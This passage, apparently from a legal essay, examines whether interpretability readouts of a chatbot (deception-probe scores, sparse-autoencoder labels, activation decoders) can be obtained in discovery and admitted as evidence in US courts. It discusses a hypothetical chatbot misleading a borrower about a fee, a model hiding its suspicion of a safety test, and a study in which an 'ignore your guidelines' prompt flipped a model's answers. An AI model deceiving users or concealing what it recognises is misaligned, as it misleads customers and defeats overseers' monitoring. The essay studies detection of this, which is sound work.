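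A developer could also use the first step against her by arguing that deception probes are so unreliable that no amount of access would let anyone prove a chatbot's state of mind, so she should get none. The same company might be telling its customers how good its monitoring is. She could reply that she wants the score only to prove that the developer had a warning.

The second step has a flaw. The safer the baseline access is, the harder it becomes to get anything more, which seems backwards. Suppose, using invented figures, that the baseline is sending questions to the old chatbot through the developer's own website. This would cost the borrower $50,000 to imitate and expose the developer to an expected loss of $5,000, a ratio of 10. A copy of the weights might cost her $2 million to imitate and carry an expected loss of $1 million, a ratio of 2, so the request fails. If the baseline had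 carried an expected loss of $50,000, its ratio would have been 1 and the request for the weights would have passed.

Measuring benefit by replacement cost also makes the weights of an expensive model look valuable as evidence even if an expert would learn little from them. The paper uses replacement cost because nobody can calculate in advance how much a piece of evidence will improve a litigant's chances, and the paper's first step should remove useless requests. In both of its worked examples, a request for full access to the weights would probably fail. That conclusion is sensible, but it seems to come from a judgement about usefulness that the formula leaves out.

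The idea that one kind of access can replace another is sounder than the formula, but it has a limit for readouts. If the issue is what the model represented internally, questioning the chatbot can't replace examining its activations. Running the old snapshot on the developer's own computers is a much better substitute. An expert who can feed in the conversation, choose the layer, read the activations and alter them to see what changes can do nearly everything she could with her own copy of the weights, without the file leaving the developer's premises.

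### A readout that nobody has made yet

In the New York litigation, OpenAI had the conversations in storage, so the question, as Lee puts it, "was never whether the data existed, but how much would be produced." In the borrower's case, the log entry of 0.97 also exists, but the developer probably discarded the activations within a second of computing them.

Lawyers generally understand Rule 34 to cover what a party already has, and not to require it to create new documents for its opponent. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, for example, a suit over software that Idaho used to set disabled people's care budgets, the plaintiffs obtained the formula, its weightings and the data behind it, but they couldn't get records of accuracy tests because the state had never done any. The judge later found the tool unconstitutional and ordered regular testing as part of the remedy.

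The line between producing a file and making a new one is not always clear. Rule 34 extends to data that the responding party must translate into a usable form, and nobody thinks a company creates evidence when it exports records from a database. In litigation over Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud, the state agency proposed to produce claimants' records by opening each screen, printing it and scanning the page. The other side said a single query would extract everything. The judge wouldn't decide the technical point without hearing from both sides' computer staff, but made clear that the agency couldn't treat the most laborious method as the only one.

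The borrower could argue that recomputing activations is a kind of query, which extracts information already implicit in two existing files, the weights and the conversation. The developer would answer that it would have to find old software, rent suitable hardware and decide what to record. Her argument is reasonable for raw activations but weaker for a probe score, which also depends on the probe, and it fails if the developer would have to train a new probe. No court seems to have considered these questions, so all three conclusions rest on analogy.

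She may avoid the problem by having her own expert do the work, since Rule 34 allows a requester to test and sample as well as to copy. Experience in the New York litigation suggests she should ask that the expert be allowed to take the results away every evening. There, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data, in a controlled environment that the court called the sandbox. In November 2024, after more than 150 hours of work, the lawyers' programs and search results disappeared from one of the machines. The newspapers said that OpenAI engineers had erased them, and OpenAI said that the newspapers had mishandled the system. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the file names and folders, so the newspapers could no longer use it to trace where their articles had gone.

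Access to the model might still not let her check the probe's score of 0.97. In a suit by Houston teachers over software that rated their performance, an expert saw far more of the program than any teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. Each teacher's score depended on every other teacher's, and nobody would give the expert all the data. Likewise, an expert with the chatbot's weights but not the probe's could build her own deception probe, but because its training examples would be different, it might give the same reply a score of 0.6.

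The judge could also appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and both sides could then question the expert about the findings. This would suit a developer that fears leaks, because only one outsider would see the weights. It would also suit a borrower who can't afford her own expert, although the judge may make the parties share the cost. But making a readout involves many debatable choices. Two opposing experts would expose those choices by disagreeing, while a single neutral expert might give the jury a number that seems to come from the court. The judge could reduce this danger by having the parties agree beforehand on the layers, probes and comparison conversations.

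Ordering the developer itself to make the readout is the most doubtful route. The nearest precedent dates from 2016, when a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The order rested on the All Writs Act, an 18th-century statute that lets courts issue orders they need to make their other orders effective. Apple refused, arguing that the government couldn't force it to create a new tool that would put other customers at risk. The FBI then found another way into the phone and the government withdrew, so the dispute ended without a decision on appeal. Meanwhile, a magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request in a drug case.

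The dispute shows how much resistance an order to build something would meet, though it didn't establish that courts can never issue one. Apple wasn't accused of anything and would have had to write new software. The borrower's request differs because the developer would be a party to a lawsuit, with duties to provide evidence, and already has a probe it could run in minutes if the old snapshot survives. If she asked for a new and better deception probe, however, the developer could repeat most of Apple's objections, and a judge would probably tell her to have her own expert build it.

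Some of what she wants is information she can get by asking questions, without requesting data. Parties in federal cases may send each other written questions, and a company has to provide someone to testify on its behalf about subjects that the other side lists. She could ask what score triggers a review and who reads the flagged replies. Companies sometimes prepare these witnesses badly. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that Wang, in her March 2026 order, found that an OpenAI witness "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" and that his answers had frustrated the examination. An engineer would need a lot of preparation to explain how his colleagues labelled thousands of transcripts two years earlier.

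### When a lawyer orders the readout

Soon after the borrower sues, the developer's lawyers will probably ask the engineers what went wrong. Suppose the engineers still have the old snapshot, run six probes and an activation-to-text decoder on the reply, and send the results to the company's general counsel. These readouts are highly relevant, but the developer will claim they are protected as work product.

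Work product is material that a party or its representative prepares because of a lawsuit, or because it expects one. An opponent can get ordinary work product only by showing that she has a substantial need for it and couldn't get the equivalent without undue hardship. Judges almost completely protect material that reveals a lawyer's own opinions and strategy. The protection is meant to let a lawyer investigate a client's case, including its weaknesses, without doing the opponent's work for her.

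This protection doesn't cover the log entry. The monitor scored the reply on the day the chatbot wrote it, as it scored every reply, and nobody was thinking about the borrower. Sending a copy to a lawyer afterwards doesn't change that. The six probes and the decoder's output are different, since the engineers ran them only because she had sued. The choice of probes might also reveal what worried the lawyers, so the developer could ask for the stronger protection too.

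Whether she could still get the lawyers' results depends largely on whether the developer kept the snapshot of the model's weights. If it did, and the judge lets her expert test the snapshot, she can make her own readouts and has little need for the developer's. If the developer deleted the snapshot, the lawyers' results may be the only internal evidence about the reply, and she has a strong claim of substantial need. The developer would then have to explain why it kept the results but deleted the snapshot, which raises separate questions about its duty to preserve evidence.

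The dispute in *Workday* suggests that companies will try to broaden work-product protection. Workday's in-house lawyers directed audits of whether its software treated groups of applicants differently. The company claimed protection for the data as well as the conclusions, arguing that a lawyer had chosen which fields to include. Cen and colleagues report that the judge asked for further argument instead of ruling. If Workday's argument succeeded for readouts, a developer could protect the activations from a conversation by having a lawyer choose which layers to record. A judge might reasonably protect the choice but still let the other side record those layers itself, because facts don't usually become protected when a lawyer investigates them.

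A developer might also route all of its interpretability research through its lawyers to shield it from discovery, including work it would have done anyway. The claim to protection wouldn't be very convincing for a monitor that runs on every conversation. It could work better for an occasional audit of how often the chatbot misleads people about money, which the company might run partly for safety and partly in case somebody sues. Judges differ on how to treat such mixed purposes, and many would ask whether the company would have done the audit in much the same form without the threat of litigation.

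Messages between the engineers and the lawyers are separately protected as confidential legal communications, and that protection can be hard to overcome. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York set aside an order that would have made OpenAI's in-house lawyers disclose their internal communications about deleted training datasets, according to Law360 (2026). But the developer can't use these protections selectively. If its expert tells the jury that its probes found no sign of deception, the developer will have to disclose the data the expert relied on, and will have difficulty withholding any probe that did find signs of deception.

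### The score, the activations and the old weights

The borrower has her best chance with the score, because it exists and bears directly on whether the developer had a warning. The developer might object that running a deception monitor doesn't prove the company believed its chatbot was deceptive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas accepted similar reasoning when X claimed that Apple must have been misleading customers about ChatGPT's safety because it restricted its own employees' use of chatbots. The court said Apple might simply have been cautious about all AI products, and it refused to order all the documents behind the policies. But it still made Apple produce the policies themselves, and the score is more like a policy than like the correspondence surrounding it.

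Along with the score, she should ask for the information needed to interpret it, including the threshold for a flag, the probe's error rates, a description of its training examples and the scores on a sample of other replies. A random sample of perhaps 10,000 would show how unusual 0.97 is, and would be far smaller than the 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to produce. For most of them she needs only the scores, not the text, which removes much of the privacy problem. The developer may say that it has no error rates. Workday told its opponents that no data evaluating its software for bias existed because the software was "an algorithm, not a model", and the judge accepted this even though a company fact sheet mentioned statistical testing for bias. It would therefore help her to read the developer's published descriptions of its monitoring before she asks.

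Her request for the activations depends on whether the developer logged them. If it did, the file for one conversation is small enough that the developer can't seriously object to the burden of producing it. If it didn't, she would be asking for the activations to be recomputed, which in practice requires access to the old weights.

She is unlikely to get a copy of the weights. The developer can say that they are its most valuable property, that thousands of other customers' chatbots may run on related versions, and that she hasn't exhausted safer sources. A judge who found *Pickett* persuasive could still allow her expert to run the snapshot on the developer's computers, under a protective order, on her conversation and a limited number of others. She would improve her chances by first getting the score and the documents, then requesting only this access and explaining which question they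 left open, such as whether the model's input included the correct loan terms when it wrote the reply.

The developer may prefer to make a concession. In the Texas case, OpenAI offered to agree that neither side would rely on its source code, or to give up any argument about technical feasibility that depended on the code. The borrower's opponent could similarly agree that its monitor flagged the reply, and promise not to argue that the chatbot's internals show an innocent mistake. A borrower with no expert and a $600 fee to recover would find that more useful than access to the weights.

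## Whether a readout is a statement: hearsay and confrontation

Suppose the developer hands over its log, and the borrower's lawyer shows the jury a line recording a deception score of 0.97. The developer's lawyer objects that this is hearsay, an out-of-court accusation that nobody can cross-examine. In a US civil trial, the objection would probably fail because the hearsay rule covers only what people assert. The objection is stronger against the words people attach to the number, such as "deception". In a criminal trial, the defendant would also have a constitutional right to question the witnesses against him, and courts have had to decide whether a computer program can be a witness.

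### Why a machine's output isn't hearsay

Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines a statement as something a person says, writes or does intending to assert a fact. Hearsay is a statement that the person made outside their testimony in the current trial, and that a party offers to prove that the assertion is true. Judges exclude it unless an exception applies, because the speaker may have lied, spoken loosely, forgotten or misperceived something, and the jury can't watch anyone question them about it.

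In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court applied this definition to laboratory equipment. Technicians had tested a driver's blood with a chromatograph, a machine that separates chemicals, which printed pages of data. The laboratory's director, who hadn't run the test, testified that the data showed alcohol and the drug PCP. The driver argued that he was entitled to question the technicians. The appeals court disagreed, two to one, reasoning that the technicians couldn't have vouched for the PCP themselves because they learned of it only from the machine. The data therefore came from the machine, and a machine can't be a declarant, the law's word for a person who makes a statement.

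The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, extended this reasoning to output that looks much more like an assertion. The law professor Andrea Roth describes the case in *Machine Testimony* (2017). Border officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado in a remote area, and he said he had still been in Mexico. An officer typed coordinates from a GPS device into Google Earth, which placed a labelled digital tack on the American side. The court accepted that the tack was an assertion, and that it would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand. Because the program had placed it, the court treated it like physical evidence, which the prosecution only had to authenticate.

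Roth still described this as the law in January 2026, in written testimony published in *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules. Her examples of computer output that isn't hearsay include a blood-alcohol level, a Fitbit reading and an answer from ChatGPT, and a probe score fits easily among them.

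Christina Cambo, an insurance defence lawyer, asked the same committee whether the definition of a declarant should include AI. A judge applying such a rule would have to decide whether the declarant was the chatbot, the probe or the decoder. Rule 801 also requires the declarant to intend to assert something, and the obvious evidence of a chatbot's intention would be another readout.

The borrower can also answer the objection by using the score to show that the developer had a warning, whether or not the warning was correct. A statement is hearsay only if a party uses it to prove that it is true, so this answer would work even if an employee had written the score by hand. Mark Abramowitz, a plaintiffs' lawyer, described a similar use of automated records in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026). He expects AI to take over the sorting of customer complaints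 at drug companies. If the software files chest pain as heartburn, the company's records will suggest that it had no warning of a serious problem. Likewise, if the probe had given the borrower's reply a score of 0.03, the developer would tell the jury that nobody had any reason to check it, and the hearsay rule wouldn't prevent that use of the score either.

### Testing a machine as a jury tests a witness

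Roth thinks that classifying machine output as physical evidence misses what makes it risky. Anyone who relies on a thermometer has to trust it, much as they would trust a person who reported the temperature, whereas they can see for themselves that a knife is a knife. She calls the ways a machine can mislead "black box dangers" and compares them with the dangers of hearsay. A machine's programming may lead it to produce falsehoods, its output may be ambiguous, or it may analyse an event wrongly.

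A deception probe could fail in all of these ways. A developer might train the probe to give its own products low scores to avoid embarrassing flags. A juror might take a score of 0.97 for a 97% probability. The probe might also flag an ordinary negative sentence as a lie. Roth excludes machine output that a party uses for a purpose other than proving what it conveys, so the borrower's argument about a warning largely avoids these dangers, but her argument that the chatbot deceived her does not.

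Even so, Roth doesn't want a hearsay rule for machines. The existing rule relies on the oath, physical presence and cross-examination, which don't suit a machine, and courts turned to machines partly because human witnesses are fallible. She wants lawmakers to set standards for design and testing, and to let the opposing party run the machine before trial with different inputs, as a lawyer puts hypothetical cases to a human expert. Parties might also have to disclose a machine's earlier outputs, as US prosecutors must disclose certain earlier statements by their witnesses. The probe's scores on other replies, particularly replies that everyone agrees were honest, would be the most useful earlier outputs for the borrower or her opponent.

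Some judges and scholars object that the real speaker is the person who designed or operated the machine, so that person should testify. Roth replies that the designer is only partly responsible for the machine's output. A human expert's opinion also draws on teachers, colleagues and textbooks, yet courts treat it as the expert's own. Her reply is stronger for a probe than for the software she had mostly in mind, because a training procedure, rather than a programmer, set the thousands of numbers that produce the score.

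Other critics say that comparing a machine with a witness is pointless because nobody can cross-examine it. Kaitlyn Stone, a lawyer who testified before the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, argued that even when a process is generally reliable, the opposing party can't challenge how it reached its conclusion in a particular case. She would rarely, if ever, admit a machine's opinion without a human expert. Welton (2024) disputes that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical, and proposes rights that depend on the machine's characteristics.

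Stone's point is only partly true of a readout. An expert who has the old snapshot and the probe can repeat the borrower's conversation, change one word and see whether the score moves. A lawyer can't do that with a human witness, who remembers the earlier question. But the lawyer still needs a person to explain why somebody labelled a training transcript as deceptive, because the experiment won't show that.

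Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn would stop comparing machines with witnesses. According to Vanderbilt University's *How to cross-examine a machine in court* (2019), Cheng thinks the focus on witnesses made sense when individuals created most evidence, and he and Nunn propose that evidence law also examine processes. That seems the better approach to a probe score, since a score can't be questioned about what it meant. Roth has extended her own analysis beyond machines, and *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* groups their output with information from animals and the statements of absent people, because cross-examination can't expose the flaws in any of them.

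### Who has to take the stand

Machine evidence raises a constitutional question when a prosecutor uses it, because the Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". The right covers testimonial statements, which here means statements made chiefly to serve as evidence in a prosecution. (The self-incrimination cases use the same word for any communication of a fact or belief.) If the person who made such a statement doesn't testify, the prosecution can use it only if that person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to question them.

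In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from laboratory analysts to prove that a substance was cocaine. The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the analysts were witnesses and that the defendant was entitled to question them. It rejected the argument that neutral scientific testing needs no such check, reasoning that cross-examination can expose an incompetent analyst as well as a dishonest one. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the court held that the prosecution couldn't send a colleague to testify in place of the analyst who had certified a blood-alcohol result. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in a separate opinion that the state hadn't relied on a machine's printout alone, and the court has never decided whether a state could do so.

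*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) closed a way around those rulings. The analyst who had tested the suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory, so the state called a substitute, who read her notes and report and gave what the state called his independent opinion that the items were illegal drugs. The Supreme Court held that when an expert relays an absent analyst's statements to support his opinion, and they support it only if true, the prosecution is offering them for their truth. It sent the case back to Arizona's courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

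These cases concern what people wrote about a machine's work. In New York, John Wakefield argued that the machine itself was the witness. Prosecutors accused him of strangling a man with a guitar amplifier cord. The state laboratory found the DNA on the cord too complex to compare with his, but TrueAllele, the DNA software whose source code many defendants have sought, produced a likelihood ratio of 5.88 billion in favour of his having contributed to it. Wakefield called the source code his accuser. When the trial judge asked how anyone cross-examines a computer program, the defence answered that its experts would review the code and that it would use their findings to question the program's creator, Mark Perlin. The judge denied access to the code, and the jury convicted Wakefield.

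In the first appeal, *People v Wakefield* (2019), New York's Appellate Division held that the report was testimonial. The judges accepted that such reports are the joint product of people and machines, and said they weren't deciding that an AI system "could never be a declarant". But Perlin had written the code and explained it at length in court, so they held that he was the declarant and that Wakefield had confronted him.

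New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, was less receptive in *People v Wakefield* (2022). The majority agreed that the report was testimonial, because the developer had prepared it at the prosecution's request for use against Wakefield. But it held that the source code was not a declarant because the code "is not an entity that can be cross-examined", and it stressed that an analyst sets TrueAllele's parameters after reviewing the data. Judge Jenny Rivera, who agreed only with the result, thought TrueAllele eliminates all but the most rudimentary human participation.

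The majority's main reason was that software can't be cross-examined and so isn't a witness. That would also be true of a dead analyst, yet the Sixth Amendment would keep his certificate from the jury precisely because he can't be cross-examined. The majority's reasoning would make accusations easiest to admit when the accuser was least accountable. The majority had a better argument in Perlin's testimony, which let the defence question somebody who understood how the software worked.

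Wakefield also argued, more narrowly, that he needed the code to question Perlin properly. The court held that he had not raised this point in time, so the argument remains open. His lawyer asked the U.S. Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hug, 2022) whether the right of confrontation requires disclosure of an AI program's source code. That court has not decided the question.

Suppose a prosecutor charges an executive at the developer with defrauding borrowers and wants to use the deception monitor against him. No person stated the 0.97 in the log, and it was recorded to help run a business, so the executive probably has no confrontation claim over it under current case law. If the prosecutor's laboratory loads the old snapshot and produces a new score for the trial, its report is testimonial under the reasoning in *Wakefield*. The person who chose the snapshot, the layer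 and the probe should have to testify. Under *Smith*, a substitute shouldn't be able to repeat that person's notes about which version of the model the laboratory tested.

The executive may still have no witness who can fill Perlin's role. An engineer can explain how she trained the probe, but she didn't write the rule it applies, and she may not know why this reply scored 0.97. A court following *Wakefield* would probably accept her anyway. His lawyer's best response would be to question her with the help of an expert, and to argue that the expert needs the probe's training data to prepare the questions.

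### From the log entry to the published paper

Back in the borrower's civil case, each thing people add to the number makes a hearsay objection more plausible.

The closest parallel to the bare score is a Swiss prosecution that Gless discusses in *AI Based Evidence in Criminal Trials*. Prosecutors used a car's drowsiness alerts as evidence that its driver had been unfit to drive. The system evaluated data such as steering and eyelid movements, and recorded a warning when the result reached a threshold set by a programmer. A deception monitor works in much the same way. In both cases a person sets the threshold, but no person states that this driver was tired or that this chatbot lied, so US courts would probably not treat either record as hearsay.

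The word "deception" heading the log's column is different, because an engineer put it there. If the borrower offers it to prove that the probe detects deception, she is relying on that engineer's assertion. She can use it against the developer, because Rule 801 lets a party use its opponent's own statements, including those an employee makes about matters within her job while she holds it. The lender, however, can object that the developer's engineer doesn't speak for the lender. The borrower might then rely on the exception for records that a business makes in the ordinary course, but that exception fits a daily log better than a column name chosen months earlier, so calling the engineer as a witness would be safer.

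If a researcher labels a component of a sparse autoencoder "hidden charges", the label is a person's written opinion, and it is hearsay if a party offers it to prove what the component represents. If a language model writes the same label, it is not hearsay, because no person made the statement. Oddly, then, a party can raise a hearsay objection to a careful annotator's label but not to an automated one. Roth warned the evidence committee that parties have a similar incentive to leave out the human expert, because doing so lets them avoid the scrutiny that applies to expert witnesses.

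The labels on a probe's training examples are human judgements too, but that doesn't make every score hearsay from the labellers. Courts don't treat each reading from a breath-testing machine as a statement by the person who certified the samples used to check it. The labellers also never saw the borrower's conversation. Their mistakes are a good reason to doubt the probe, and a judge can consider them when deciding whether it is reliable.

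A decoder's sentence, such as "The assistant is aware that a fee applies", looks more like hearsay than any other readout, but it has the same status as the Google Earth tack because a program made the assertion. Roth advised the committee not to use the word "opinion" in a new rule on machine evidence, because parties might avoid the rule by arguing that only humans have opinions. A similar argument, that only humans make statements, would take a decoder's sentence outside the hearsay rule. But if an expert reads 20 such sentences, cites one, and tells the jury that the chatbot knew about the fee, the conclusion is hers, and the lawyers can question her about the 19 sentences she didn't mention.

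The hearsay rule applies to published findings because people write them, but it would give developers little protection when they are sued. Anthropic's paper on its decoder reported signs that Claude suspected it was in a safety test but didn't write that. If a customer sued Anthropic over that model, she could offer the finding as the company's own statement. The rule on opponents' statements doesn't require the writer to have first-hand knowledge. A company can also make a readout its own by adopting it, for example by writing to a customer that its monitor identified a reply as deceptive. Anthropic could still dispute the finding at trial and ask the judge to let the jury see the paper's caveats.

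The same paper is much less useful against anyone other than Anthropic. A borrower suing another developer could not offer it as that company's own statement, so she would need an expert who relied on the paper and could establish it as a reliable authority. The rule favors developers that never publish their findings, since they have made no statement for an opponent to use.

### If the chatbot admits that it lied

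The borrower's lawyer might skip the readouts and ask the old chatbot whether it lied about the fee. If it answers, "Yes, I misled you," the hearsay rule doesn't cover that answer, just as it doesn't cover the probe score, because the chatbot isn't a person. For the same reason, the answer isn't an employee's admission. A jury might still find it the most persuasive evidence in the case.

Kristina Šekrst, a researcher at the University of Zagreb, argues in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a model's reply describing an internal state is evidence for what it says only if the reply refers to the system that produced it and the state it describes helped to cause it. A recording of someone saying that it is raining is not evidence of today's weather, however truthful the speaker was, because today's weather did not help to cause the words.

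She tested two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers released copies saved during training. She ran the same 40 test items, many about consciousness and inner life, on 66 of these copies and on three later stages of OLMo 2, producing about 90,000 pieces of text. She also counted phrases in four collections of training data to see where the models' descriptions of themselves came from.

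The early models mostly failed the condition about reference. In 42,500 samples from one Pythia model, the speaker saying "I" was an AI only 62 times, and she judged all 62 accidental. The OLMo 2 model, before any assistant training, produced 765 such passages, but 74% of them came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot, which it could do without describing itself.

Her counts also suggest a source for the denials that users often see. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's training text. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in text that closely matches OLMo 2's general training text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the much smaller set of example dialogues that someone selected to teach OLMo 2 to act as an assistant. The training data is therefore enough to explain a denial of consciousness, whether or not any internal state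 also contributes to it.

The finished assistant's answers also changed with the wording of the prompt, as a suggestible witness's answers change with the wording of a question. When it was asked whether it was conscious, 23 of 25 answers were no. When it was told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 were yes. When the researcher demanded one word with no hedging, nine of 25 were yes. In a separate test using several questions about inner life, the model gave denials in 58.8% of answers when asked directly and in 92% when the prompt first told it that it had no inner life.

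Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better as evidence than trained admissions, so a chatbot's statement that it would never mislead a customer should not help the developer. Her models, however, have at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems. She claims only that nobody has shown them to meet the condition about causes, and does not rule out that their internal states play a part. Questions about consciousness are also harder to answer than questions about a loan. If the loan terms are in the conversation, a chatbot may be able to report accurately that they include a fee but still be unreliable about why it denied this.

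A readout usually does better on reference, because it is clear which system it describes. The 0.97 comes from the activations of the model that answered the borrower. The exception is a reading taken by replaying her conversation through another model. Reference is also less certain for an activation oracle, because it is a modified copy of the chatbot, and its report of what "the model" believed may reflect the oracle's own interpretation of the text.

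A readout automatically meets half of the causal condition, because its score is calculated from the activations and would have differed if they had. The other half, that deceit rather than a style of sentence caused those activations, remains unproven. Šekrst's remedy is to alter the state while keeping the prompt fixed, which works only if someone has identified that state independently. She rejects an experiment in which researchers built a "consciousness" direction by comparing a model's claims to be conscious with its denials, because that direction may capture only a tendency to give one answer. A probe trained on a model's replies when told to lie and when told to be honest has a similar weakness.

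Lindsey's planted concepts satisfy this part of her test, in a narrow setting and only some of the time. The borrower's expert could try something similar. She would first use factual questions unrelated to lying to find how the chatbot represents the fee. Then she would rerun the original conversation, suppress that representation while the chatbot writes its reply, and see whether the deception score falls. She should also suppress an unrelated representation of the same size, to check that the score doesn't fall after any interference with the activations. A clear result would show that the score depended on the chatbot's representation of the fee. That would be much better evidence than the chatbot's confession, but it still wouldn't prove an intention to deceive.

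The federal rules generally require a human witness to have personal knowledge of what she describes, a rough legal counterpart to Šekrst's condition about causes. They impose no such requirement on a chatbot or a decoder, so a judge who wanted to see the experiment before admitting the output of either one would have to demand it under the rules on relevance and reliability.

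## Whether a readout is reliable enough to admit

A probe score isn't hearsay, but a judge can still keep it from the jury. If the borrower offers her probe score of 0.97 as proof that the chatbot lied, she will need an expert to explain it, and the judge must first decide whether the expert's method is reliable. No judge seems to have ruled on the reliability of an interpretability readout, but many have ruled on lie detectors and nearly always excluded the results.

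She needs less if she only wants to show that the developer had a warning. An engineer can testify from personal knowledge that the monitor logged 0.97 and that staff reviewed scores of that size. Those are facts about the company and involve no opinion about the chatbot. The developer could still object under Rule 403, which allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Jurors who see "deception: 0.97" may well conclude that the chatbot was almost certainly lying, whatever the lawyers tell them.

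### What a judge has to find

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show the judge that the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the expert applied them reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule has stated that the party must show each of these to be more likely than not. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee's chair, federal judge Jesse Furman, writes that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury as matters of weight.

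In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge deciding whether to admit scientific testimony may consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its error rate, whether any standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. The court meant these factors as a guide, not a checklist. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), it held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. It later extended the judge's task of screening expert testimony to engineers and other technical experts.

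Appeals courts defer to trial judges on whether evidence is reliable enough to admit, so one judge could admit a deception probe, another could exclude the same probe, and both rulings might survive an appeal.

### Blood pressure, polygraphs and brain scans

The general-acceptance test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a man on trial for murder offered testimony from William Marston, a psychologist. Marston tried to detect lies by measuring blood pressure during questioning, on the theory that the effort of lying raises it. An appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal to hear him because physiologists and psychologists had not generally accepted Marston's method. *Daubert* ended general acceptance as the sole test in federal courts, though some states still use it.

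In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a military rule that banned all polygraph evidence. (This was Military Rule of Evidence 707, which is unrelated to the federal proposal on AI evidence with the same number, discussed later in this section.) An airman whose urine contained methamphetamine had denied using drugs, and a polygraph examiner had found no sign of deception. Justice Clarence Thomas cited research that put the polygraph's accuracy at about 87% and other research that put it at little better than a coin toss. The court held that because scientists disagreed so widely, the military could exclude the evidence without violating the airman's right to present a defence.

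Four justices also thought polygraph evidence intrudes on the jury's job of deciding who is telling the truth. That reason applies poorly to a chatbot. Jurors can watch a human witness hesitate, but the borrower's jury will have only a transcript, in which the false sentence about the fee looks like a true one.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by three other justices who agreed with the result, noted that the government relied on polygraphs for vital security decisions while telling the court how inaccurate they were. A developer that runs a deception monitor on every reply and then tells a judge that the monitor is too unreliable for a jury would invite the same criticism. The developer could fairly answer that even a monitor that is usually wrong can be an inexpensive way to choose which conversations an employee should read.

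The closest precedent is *United States v. Semrau* (2012), because it involved brain scans. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist charged with defrauding public health insurers, hired Steven Laken, whose company sold lie detection by functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Laboratory studies reported accuracy of 86% to 97%. The magistrate judge accepted that researchers could test the method and had published peer-reviewed work on it. But nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory, and scientists who accepted the scans for other purposes had not generally accepted them for detecting lies.

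Laken's procedure weakened the evidence further. He scanned Semrau on two subjects, and the second scan classified him as deceptive. Laken blamed fatigue and scanned him again, this time with a favourable result. The courts treated the repeat scan as a departure from his own protocol. He also conceded that he couldn't say whether any single answer was true, only whether Semrau was truthful overall. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under Rule 702 and, separately, under Rule 403, partly because the prosecutors had no chance to take part in the testing.

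The borrower could distinguish her case on several of these points. Her probe scored one particular reply as the chatbot wrote it, while Semrau was scanned years after he sent the bills. A snapshot of the chatbot doesn't get tired, and the other side's expert can repeat the test on it. An expert can also ask the old snapshot ten thousand questions with known answers and count the probe's mistakes on that model, which no polygraph examiner could do with an airman.

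She would have more trouble with the point that the lies were produced in a laboratory. The volunteers in the brain-scan studies lied because a researcher asked them to, and many of the deceptive transcripts used to develop today's probes exist because researchers told a model to lie. As far as anyone knows, nobody told the lender's chatbot to lie about the fee, so a probe that performs well on instructed lies may do badly on whatever the chatbot was doing.

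### Probes, components and decoders under *Daubert*

Anyone with the weights and a set of labelled transcripts can test a probe, though the test can be no better than the labels. An expert who names a sparse autoencoder's component "hidden charges" can test that name by predicting which new passages will activate it. If half the passages that do are about lottery tickets, the name is wrong. Decoders are harder to test because litigants usually most want a sentence about reasoning the chatbot never wrote down, which can't be checked against a transcript. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp could mark an activation oracle's answers right or wrong only because they used models that held a known secret word.

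Researchers have published a great deal on all three methods, much of it very recently, and have openly reported failures. But publication of a general technique doesn't show that one developer's private version is reliable. The New Jersey court that ordered disclosure of the DNA program TrueAllele made much the same point about software, and a judge could reasonably want a test of this probe by someone outside the company.

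Components and decoders don't have an error rate in the ordinary sense. An expert can report how often a component reappears when she trains another autoencoder, but a component can reappear every time and still have a misleading name. For a decoder, she would have to decide what counts as one error in a sentence such as "The assistant is aware that a fee applies and is avoiding the subject", which contains at least two claims. Probes do have error rates, but lawyers and jurors easily misread them, so these rates need a separate discussion.

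Standards are the weakest point for every kind of readout. For breath-testing machines, states approve models, fix calibration schedules and certify operators. No comparable body decides which layer a deception probe should read, how many honest replies it must get right, or how an examiner should word a question to an oracle. A standard would have to be detailed, because a probe's performance depends heavily on the pair of instructions used to train it, as Natarajan and colleagues found. Without one, an expert could try six probes and testify about the one that best supported her side, and her opponent would struggle to name a rule she had broken, whereas Laken at least had a protocol to depart from.

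General acceptance depends on how the expert describes her method. Interpretability researchers widely accept probes and sparse autoencoders as research tools, but they don't generally accept that a high score on a deception probe shows that a model lied. Several of the papers quoted earlier were written to warn against that conclusion. The judges in *Semrau* drew the same distinction about brain scans.

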